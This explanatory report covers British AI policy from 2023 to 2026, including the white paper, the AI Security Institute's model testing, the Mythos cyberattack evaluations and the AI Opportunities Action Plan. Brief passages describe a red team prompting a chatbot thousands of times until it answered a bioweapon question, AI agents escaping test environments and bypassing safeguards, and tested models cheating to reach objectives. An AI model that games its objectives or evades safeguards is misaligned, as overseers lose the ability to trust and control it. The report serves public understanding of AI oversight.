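# John Thornhill on Britain's national AI policy

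## John Thornhill and the 2023 white paper on AI regulation

John Thornhill has been innovation editor of the *Financial Times* (FT) since 2016 and writes its weekly column on the impact of technology. He joined the paper in 1988, according to an older biography, NGMF's *John Thornhill*, or in 1989, according to Media Focus, a podcast that featured him. He was a correspondent in Moscow, ran the Paris bureau, edited the paper's Asian and European coverage, and became news editor in 2009 and deputy editor in 2012.

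He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed site that reports on European start-ups. Slush's *John Thornhill*, a speaker profile from the Helsinki technology conference, lists him as Sifted's editorial director. The podcast Media Focus presents the site as an antidote to Silicon Valley culture. In 2023, he and his colleague Madhumita Murgia presented the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series on the FT podcast Tech Tonic about how close researchers were to human-level AI and whether it might threaten humanity's existence. Their guests disagreed sharply. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, was worried, but Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, was not. The second episode included the debate over regulation.

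Three prime ministers have made Britain's AI policy since 2023: the Conservative Rishi Sunak, then Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham of Labour. The main dates are these:

- 29 March 2023 (Sunak): the white paper on AI regulation.
- November 2023 (Sunak): the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most capable models and whose purpose ministers set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).
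- February 2024 (Sunak): the government's response to the consultation on the white paper.
- July 2024: Starmer becomes prime minister after Labour wins the general election.
- January 2025 (Starmer): the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a programme for growth and investment.
- 14 February 2025 (Starmer): the Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, a date that its leaders, Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, record.
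- July 2026: Burnham succeeds Starmer and, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, describe, inherits the Institute and puts AI under an enlarged business department.

### What the white paper proposed

A white paper is a British government document that sets out proposed policy, usually before anyone drafts a law. The UK government (2023) gave this one the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, promised in the foreword a "common-sense, outcomes-oriented approach" and tied it to the aim of making Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. There would be no new AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, each in its own field:

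1. Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack throughout its life.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out that a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions, in a degree of detail that fits the risk.
3. Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
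4. Accountability and governance: identifiable people should answer for what the system does.
5. Contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should have a way to dispute it.

The 2023 white paper identifies AI systems by two traits instead of a fixed definition: adaptivity, meaning that a system draws on patterns it found in training and that no programmer wrote down, and autonomy, meaning that it can act without a person directing each step. The policy targets uses of AI rather than the technology, so a chatbot that recommends shoes and one that gives medical advice would answer to different regulators even if they ran on the same model.

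Ministers put off legislation because they feared that rigid new duties would burden firms, especially small ones, and would fit the technology badly within a few years. They also wanted regulators to try out the principles before parliament fixed anything in law. The principles therefore began without legal force. Ministers expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to require regulators to have "due regard" to them. Even that law would have been modest, since such a duty binds only regulators and gives them no new power to inspect or fine companies.

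Early reviews split over whether the scheme could work. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, thought that regulators who know their own sectors could produce rules that fit the context and some new ideas. They were less sure about the central government's growing emphasis on innovation. A contributor to the Westminster news site PoliticsHome accepted much of the white paper's diagnosis, including its definition of AI, but found the remedy a "huge disappointment" that amounted to principles and exhortation.

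### A worked example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retail chain buys software that runs on a general-purpose language model and uses it to screen 2,000 job applications, and the software rejects 1,800 before a person has read any of them. Existing law already applied to such a case in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation, in *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023), listed statutes that already covered AI, including the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability, and the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to process personal data fairly.

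Two regulators would have the strongest claim to act. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could ask whether the retailer told applicants about the software, whether it had a lawful basis for using their data, and whether rejected applicants could get a human to reconsider. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act. If the software marked applicants down for gaps in employment, and so rejected more women than men, that could be indirect discrimination unless the retailer could justify the practice. The commission could investigate, but an applicant seeking compensation would normally have to bring a claim at an employment tribunal.

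These powers leave gaps between them. An applicant who receives a two-line rejection has no obvious reason to suspect discrimination and cannot see how the software ranked everyone else. If a manager glances at the ranking and clicks "approve", the retailer may argue that a person made the decision, which would exempt it from the safeguards for wholly automated decisions. One regulator looks mainly at how data is handled and the other at unequal outcomes, and neither is responsible for judging the system as a whole. The government saw this problem. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the government's plan included central coordination to clarify responsibility for risks that cut across sectors.

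Coordination does not reach the company that made the underlying model. The retailer cannot retrain the model, and thousands of other employers may be using it with the same flaw. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie uses this point to argue for a single regulator, because government can impose a requirement about model behaviour once on the frontier companies, which have the expertise and means to meet it, or thousands of times on intermediaries, which have neither. The argument is strong for properties of the model, such as Ritchie's example of its resistance to users who try to talk it out of its safeguards. It is weaker for hiring bias, which also depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's chosen cut-off. Regulating models would fill one gap in the retailer example, but the employer's regulators would still have most of their work to do.

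### Thornhill's writing, and Britain between the EU and the US

Thornhill's opinion of the scheme is hard to establish. A limited search outside the FT's paywalled archive found no column of his on the white paper, light-touch regulation or Britain's position between the EU and the US, and his general writing on AI does not make his views on them clear. In an undated column, however, he asks for more control over foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. He cites a proposal from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI for an expert review board that would agree standard access rules before developers release such models. He concludes that until effective collective governance is in place, it is "far from clear that democracy will win" its race with disruption.

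The passage is compatible with either side of the British argument, since that column is not about Britain and a board that sets norms for a research community needs no act of parliament. But it does concern release, which the white paper largely left alone because it focused on uses. Another of his pieces, *AI is the frenemy of freedom*, listed on the Benton Institute's *John Thornhill* page, begins with a different kind of harm. The owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used facial recognition to identify lawyers from firms that were suing it and keep them out of concerts and games. In Britain, the existing regulators would handle a case like that.

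Commentators usually place Britain's approach to AI regulation between those of the EU and the US. The EU's approach has been fairly steady. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk, counts recruitment software as high risk and puts duties on the supplier as well as the employer. Under the Act, the retailer's software would have faced requirements on data, documentation and human oversight that no British statute sets in those terms.

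American policy on AI regulation changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026, so Britain's position relative to the US shifted much more than its own policy did. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, in Quartz, reported that at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 Sunak warned against rushing to regulate before understanding AI, while the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, wanted immediate action on "the full spectrum" of risks. Under Donald Trump, the White House turned against regulation by the American states. City AM, in *US sets AI standard, leaving Britain on the back foot*, described an order that came with a task force to challenge state laws and a hint that federal broadband money might depend on cooperation. In May 2026, Olson (2026) wrote in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* that the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and was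 exploring standards.

### Whether to legislate

Supporters of waiting argue first that early rules for a fast-changing technology soon go out of date. Nikhil Rathi, the head of Britain's financial regulator, took this position in December 2025, when the regulator warned that the EU had moved too early, as Gerace (2025) reported in *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says*. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, because the European Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter on them before passing the act in 2024. Supporters also make a commercial argument. City AM, in *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*, quoted the view that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment and given companies freedom to operate.

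Procedural rules mostly stay relevant even as technical details go out of date. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let inspectors in, does not depend on how next year's models work. Ignorance of the risks is also not much of an excuse by now. GlobalCapital pointed out in *The UK needs better AI governance* that recent AI-led cyberattacks matched risks regulators had flagged almost six months before.

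Burnham's ministers rely more on an argument about access. Responding to calls for a law to slow frontier AI, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that it would be "counterproductive" if a legal step lost Britain access to the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, he added that developers build these models first in the US and then, after a lag, in China, so no country could pass such a law on its own. There is some evidence that goodwill helps. Cavanaugh and Singer report that the Institute was the only body outside the US to which Anthropic, an American developer, gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026. But Anthropic chose to grant that access and could withdraw it. A law that only required incident reports would also give developers far less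 reason to stay away than one that slowed frontier AI.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the fullest case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. Like ministers, the committee starts from growth. It argues that Britain will gain from AI only if people across the economy adopt it, and that people will not adopt what they do not trust. It says that recent incidents have damaged that trust, and mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee identifies ten gaps in British protection. Britain has no statutory power to demand access to a model, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power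 to stop a dangerous system. The list also covers developers' internal use of models before release, and the release of models that nobody can recall once the public has downloaded them.

Reynolds's objection about a single country is strong against the more ambitious items, since a British order to halt training in California would be hard to enforce. The objection is weaker against conditions on selling in Britain. The EU already imposes such conditions on foreign developers in its own market, although Britain's market is smaller and a developer might more readily do without it. The two sides disagree about how much developers would accept to keep British customers, which neither can show in advance.

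### From the 2024 response to Labour's promised bill

Sunak's government shifted slightly before it left office. In its February 2024 response, it kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, but conceded that every country would probably need legislation once it understood the risks better. PYMNTS reported in *UK Government Breaks With EU, Takes Pro-Innovation AI Approach* that ministers also set up a team to monitor risks across sectors and announced nine research hubs. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a research body that studies data and AI, credited the government with strengthening an approach that had begun as light-touch. Technology industry figures were harsher, telling PoliticsHome in *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* that the country urgently needed new laws.

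Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. This was narrower than the EU's act, and it differed from the white paper's approach because it targeted developers rather than uses. In that July's King's Speech, which set out its legislative programme, the Labour government said it intended to find appropriate legislation but included no AI bill. The law firm BCLP wrote in *AI in 2025* that progress then seemed to stall. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Starmer's government saw AI as a key to economic growth. In January 2025, Starmer said that Britain would test AI long before it regulated it.

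Burnham's government has sent mixed signals on AI regulation. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Business Quarter, in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), took this as leaving room for rules on frontier developers. A few weeks later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found ministers struggling to agree how far such rules should go and which risks to address.

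That same month the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right and parliament passes it, the clause would provide some of what the Commons committee found missing, though in a cyber security bill rather than an AI law. It would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that one country cannot legislate in this field.

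The dedicated bill that Labour promised has not appeared. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that by December 2026 ministers wanted international agreement first and planned to seek common safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Days later, Reynolds ruled out a British law on frontier models. The prime minister and the intelligence service MI6 had both given public warnings that week, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

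## The AI Safety Institute and Britain's claim to lead on AI safety

While ministers put off legislation, they built up the Institute, and Britain's claim to lead the world on AI safety rests largely on it. Asked in September 2026 why Anthropic had just released a model without letting the Institute test it, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the Institute the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

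### From taskforce to Institute

The Institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it and gave it an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and promised it the same agility and delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

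Sunak launched the permanent Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In the Institute's founding paper, the UK government asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on safety and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. The same paper ruled out a regulatory role.

The AI Security Institute says on an undated page about its work that it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also reports having priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI models, and more than £15 million available for grants to outside researchers.

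Many of the people the Institute needs could earn more at the companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and short of resources. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the Institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay.

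### How the Institute tests models

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. The developer first has to agree to provide the model. The Institute's researchers then give the model tasks that measure what it can do, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. A red team, whose members act as attackers, tries to get past its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one session in which a chatbot refused to answer a question about a biological weapon. The red team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered.

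Developers can then fix the flaws before the public gets the model. The Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025, according to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. CEPA reports that the Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The tests catch flaws that developers have left in place, but they cannot show that no others remain.

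The Institute publishes many of its findings and gives away much of its software. Its best-known tool is Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of the software behind its research, along with a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

But the Institute has no powers under any act of parliament. It cannot fine a developer or delay a release. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. If it finds a serious flaw, it can warn the developer, tell ministers and publish its findings, but the developer decides what to do.

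### Thornhill and the Institute

A search outside the FT's archive also found no column, podcast or interview in which Thornhill gives an opinion of the Institute, its renaming or Britain's claim to lead on AI safety. Nor did it find any interview he conducted with people who have run or advised the Institute.

When the Institute opened, Thornhill was working with Murgia on a podcast series about a closely related question. The Financial Times released the first episode of *Superintelligent AI* on 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Besides Bengio and LeCun, they spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been warning about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. The episode's reading list included *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay that Hogarth, the Institute's first chair, had written for the FT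 shortly before he took charge of the taskforce. Its inclusion does not show what Thornhill thought of the essay or the Institute.

His undated column on foundation models, which cites the Stanford proposal for standard access rules, is closer to the Institute's work. Britain has no such rules, and each developer decides what to share with the Institute and when. But someone who wanted these rules could still see the Institute as a good start.

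### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the Institute on 14 February 2025. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Fortune (2025) reported that the government would work with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and hoped for similar partnerships with other AI companies. Ministers therefore wanted to use the products of firms whose models their Institute was testing. Later that month, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told parliament that none of the growth Labour expected from AI would be possible without reducing the risks.

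Critics thought the new name narrowed the Institute's remit. Kyle's department announced that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which left problems like the one in the recruitment example to existing regulators. AI Now, an American research group, pointed to a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, where the models' weaknesses could endanger the security they were meant to protect.

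Another worry was that the Institute would look only at what criminals and hostile states might do with AI. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared this in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* to asking who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. A system that malfunctions while running a power grid can do great damage even if everyone involved means well.

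Kyle denied that he was ignoring such accidents. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he cited a scientific report led by Bengio on the possible risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The Institute's later work supports him. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that in July 2026 the Institute published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective, which is a fault in the system regardless of who is using it. But the critics were right about bias, because ministers had deliberately left it out.

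### The Mythos evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. The Institute had early access and tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The blog AppSec Adventures summarised the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

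A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first scouting to full control. The Institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The average is a better guide to how far the model had moved ahead, because with only ten attempts, three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

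The simulated company was also an easy target because it had no active defenders or security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. According to The Decoder, the Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. It was still unknown whether the model could break into well-defended systems, and the Institute planned to test this with monitoring and live responses.

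A month later the Institute tested a newer version. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). In November 2025 the Institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or increasing almost threefold in a year. In February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means an almost sixfold increase in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate, though the Institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

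On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic's announcement, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do work that had once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in systems. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Institute's results contributed to the warning.

The US government took more control. Olson reported that by early May, Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for security testing. By June there were restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, and White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). The Institute had helped establish what Mythos could do, but this gave Britain no say in who could use it.

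### Access that depends on consent

The most serious objection to the Institute's model is that companies can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also provide solutions. His government pointed out that the Institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

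That defence looked weaker later in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the request also covered OpenAI, and that Anthropic declined for the second time within a month to submit a model. The Institute regained access after 17 days. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) had already described the arrangement as a system of patronage that depended on the American companies and, officials suspected, on the American government.

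Supporters of voluntary access can reply that developers have their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI got a list of dangerous flaws in GPT-5 in time to fix them, and the quick return of access suggests that nobody wanted a lasting break. A law would help if a company chose to refuse, but much less if the US government told an American company to refuse, because the company would probably obey its own government over Britain's.

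The Institute's dependence on goodwill also makes its position in British politics awkward. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that it was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. In September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

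### Influence abroad

Britain has no leading AI company of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. On this view, Britain can study frontier models but has little influence over how companies build or sell them, and the events of June and September 2026 support that conclusion.

Chatham House argues that technical credibility, which the Institute has, can bring frontier systems under control, and that competition between countries will not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the Institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Olson went further in May 2026 and argued that Britain was better placed than the US to oversee AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees the Institute as central to Britain's role in international discussions, but it wants Britain to back companies that could give the country something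 to offer the US and China in return for their technology.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. That number overstates Britain's influence a little, since the US announced its own institute in the same week as Britain. The spread of Inspect is better evidence of that influence, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the US, use it voluntarily. In 2026 the Institute deepened its partnership with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI.

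These successes are in methods for testing models, which are of limited use to an institute that cannot get the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the Institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help private British firms become trusted testers of AI, and that it do more research on how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. The first proposal would need a political decision to widen the Institute's remit.

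The Institute does have influence with the prime minister. At the end of November 2026 its directors warned him, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were very uncertain about this. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He admitted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can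 use the presidency to lead on global safeguards, but only if it can bring in the US and China.

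## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and dependence on foreign technology

The Institute tests models built mostly by American companies. The AI Opportunities Action Plan is about how Britain could build and use more AI of its own. Soon after Labour took office, Peter Kyle commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who, according to The Spectator, advised both Sunak and Starmer. The UK government published it in January 2025. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) records that ministers accepted the plan's 50 recommendations and that Clifford stepped down as an adviser that July.

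Thirty of the recommendations deal with foundations such as compute, data, skills and regulation, and another 19 with getting public services and businesses to use AI. The plan's best-known ambition is that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", but the part that goes with it, on home-grown companies, has only one recommendation, a new unit called UK Sovereign AI.

Clifford called his plan an asymmetric bet. If progress in AI slows, he argued, Britain will still benefit from today's tools and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, a country with no stake in the technology will have to accept decisions made abroad. Blair and Hague (2025), a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, backed him in The Times and wanted ministers to fund projects without the usual Treasury business cases. The trained people and well-kept data in the plan are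 useful whatever happens, but a public stake in a frontier company could lose all its value.

### How the plan would work

Clifford's most ambitious target was at least a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups. He expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the expansion would require about two and a half times the spending on chips.

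But he also assumed that AI's demand for compute would keep growing fourfold every year. At that rate, demand would rise twentyfold in just over two years and about a thousandfold in five. The expansion could let British universities and start-ups train several models a year, as Clifford intended, but it would not let them compete with the largest American developers.

He also did not expect public computers to meet most of the country's needs. He distinguished sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, from domestic compute, which private companies own and run in Britain, and international compute, which Britain can use through agreements with allies. Sovereign compute would almost certainly be the smallest of the three. A data centre in Wales would count as domestic even if an American company owned it and filled it with American chips, so Britain could gain a lot of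 domestic compute and remain just as dependent on foreign suppliers.

Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones to attract private money. In these areas the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. He favoured places that already had energy capacity, such as former industrial towns, and suggested the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority at Culham as a pilot.

Britain has public data that foreign developers cannot easily get elsewhere. Clifford asked ministers to open at least five valuable datasets through a new National Data Library, and to assemble a copyright-cleared collection of British media to license abroad. He also wanted to offer rare data and compute together to start-ups deciding where to settle. Health data is the most valuable and the hardest to use. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) calls NHS and other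 public data a potentially decisive asset, but says fragmented systems and failures of public trust have kept it inaccessible for years.

The government would also become a better customer. Officials would look for useful tools, pilot them quickly and spread the successful ones across the country. Clifford wanted the state to pay start-ups for each bidding round they passed, which would help firms that cannot afford to bid unpaid.

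UK Sovereign AI would go further and invest in companies directly. It could also offer them sites for compute, access to public data and help recruiting from overseas. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford compared this to the work of Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, when both actively helped build industries. He thought the leading companies were too far ahead for the market alone to fund a new challenger.

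### What the government had delivered

In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. These were its main results:

| Part of the plan | What ministers reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public compute | The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, running since July 2025; £2 billion committed to the twentyfold expansion; a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge due by spring 2026 |
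| AI Growth Zones | Five zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland; £28.2 billion of investment; more than 15,000 jobs |
| Public data | Over £100 million for the National Data Library; up to £600 million, shared with the Wellcome charity, for a health data service |
| Government as customer | AI assistance on a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans; an AI note-taker for 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities |
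| Home-grown companies | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, with its next phase due to start in April 2026 |

Some of this has been delivered, including the X-rays and the Bristol supercomputer, but much of the rest is money set aside or a decision to begin. Ministers listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the jobs still to do. Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, called the response to the anniversary a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

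The review did not include a figure for progress towards the twentyfold target for public compute. For data centres as a whole, The Spectator put Britain's operating capacity at 1.8 gigawatts in 2025 and expected the country to miss its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. Even if all existing capacity were suitable for AI, it would have to grow by about 27% a year to meet the target.

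The main obstacle is the high price of electricity and gas in Britain. According to The Spectator, industry pays four times as much for energy as it does in the US. The government has offered discounts to growth zones in Scotland and north-east England. In *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke had doubted that Britain had the hardware and energy infrastructure for the plan, and warned that AI could entrench regional inequalities.

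Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, also said that Britain lacked digital infrastructure, just as Starmer promised £1 billion for compute. Huang had a commercial interest in expanding that infrastructure. The Financial Times' *Nvidia chief says UK lacks digital infrastructure* reported that Nvidia was pursuing "sovereign AI" deals, and that two cloud companies planned British sites with thousands of its latest chips.

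The investment figures are harder to check. When the plan came out, ministers announced £14 billion from Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl. The Adam Smith Institute's *If the UK wants AI Action* pointed out at once that the companies had committed this money but not yet invested it. A year later, ministers credited the growth zones with £28.2 billion but did not separate what companies had spent from what they had promised. Most of it had probably not been spent, since the zones had been designated but not yet delivered. The figures also imply almost £1.9 million of investment for each job, so the zones will do more for Britain's computing capacity than for employment.

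The gains in public services had not yet shown up in the national figures. The Financial Times article *Not using AI in public services would mean ‘choosing decline’* reports that public sector productivity grew by 0.4% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025, below an earlier ten-year average of 0.7%. This is weak evidence against the tools, because many were still on trial. Clifford had never promised easy savings. According to the New Statesman (2026), he thought that government had no convenient "holes" for AI to plug, and that ministers would have to do the "hard and painful" work of rebuilding parts of the state around it.

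### Thornhill on money for growing companies

A limited search outside the FT's archive found no column by Thornhill on the Action Plan or on AI in public services. He has, however, discussed how European start-ups struggle to raise enough money once they begin to grow, a problem that matters a great deal to Clifford's hope of national champions.

In 2026 Thornhill discussed European technology with the broadcaster Andrew Keen at DLD, a conference in Munich. By Keen's summary, Thornhill accepted that European regulation was complex and late-stage capital for start-ups was scarce, but he was more optimistic than Keen's other guests. He saw resilient founders building global companies instead of "European champions", and centres of innovation in London, Berlin, Stockholm and elsewhere. He also thought that fields such as synthetic biology and materials science might at last help Europe commercialise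 its research. It is unclear from these remarks whether he would want the British state to buy shares in AI companies.

Thornhill (2026) returned to the subject that June in *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles*, when the EU published a package of measures on technological sovereignty. He welcomed the package as a sign that Europe was adapting to Donald Trump's way of doing politics, and was glad that the EU had avoided a conflict it would lose. The Week's *Europe* quotes him on the continent's "thousands of world-class scientists and researchers" and on how much could change if Europe could raise venture capital on the American scale. Britain is outside the EU, but he counts its companies among Europe's successes. In the Financial Times column, he says that three AI start-ups, two in London and one in Paris, had raised a total of $2.8 billion in seed rounds, normally a start-up's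 first substantial funding.

That is about four times the Sovereign AI Unit's maximum budget. The unit therefore cannot pay for a frontier developer by itself, and its early projects have been much smaller. It gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium that is building a dataset for drug discovery, and allocated public compute to researchers and start-ups. Its chair, James Wise, comes from the venture capital firm Balderton, which helped launch the campaign for European technology that Thornhill describes in his column, so he should know where private money is scarce. But if Thornhill is right that the shortage comes late in a company's growth, when companies need the largest sums, £500 million will not go far.

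Other evidence supports Thornhill's concern about capital. Mishcon de Reya's *The tech drain and what we can do about it* (2025) summarises a House of Lords committee report that found a "national crisis of growth", in which Britain was excellent at discovery and at starting companies but chronically failed to expand them.

Foreign takeovers are part of the worry, though it is not unusual for a British start-up to be sold to a larger company. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Start ups and scale ups* (2026), 87% of the British technology companies whose venture capital investors sold out in 2024 went to a buyer, and only 1.4% listed on a stock market. The share that went to buyers was almost the same in the US, at 86%, and higher in France and Germany. For sovereignty, it matters more who the buyer is, and American firms made 37% of the foreign acquisitions in Britain worth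 £1 million or more. It can also be unclear which companies count as British. Clifford's plan names DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners" even though Alphabet owns it.

### Dependence on American companies

The plan's critics object that ministers have pursued computing capacity and foreign investment without gaining much control. Their main example is a set of deals from September 2025, in which Nscale, a young British company, joined Nvidia and OpenAI in the Stargate UK data-centre project and joined Microsoft to build what would be the country's largest supercomputer. Prescott (2025), in *We need overseas AI expertise — but must manage the risks too*, noted that Nscale had yet to file any accounts, and wrote that the company put "a British face" on billions of foreign capital.

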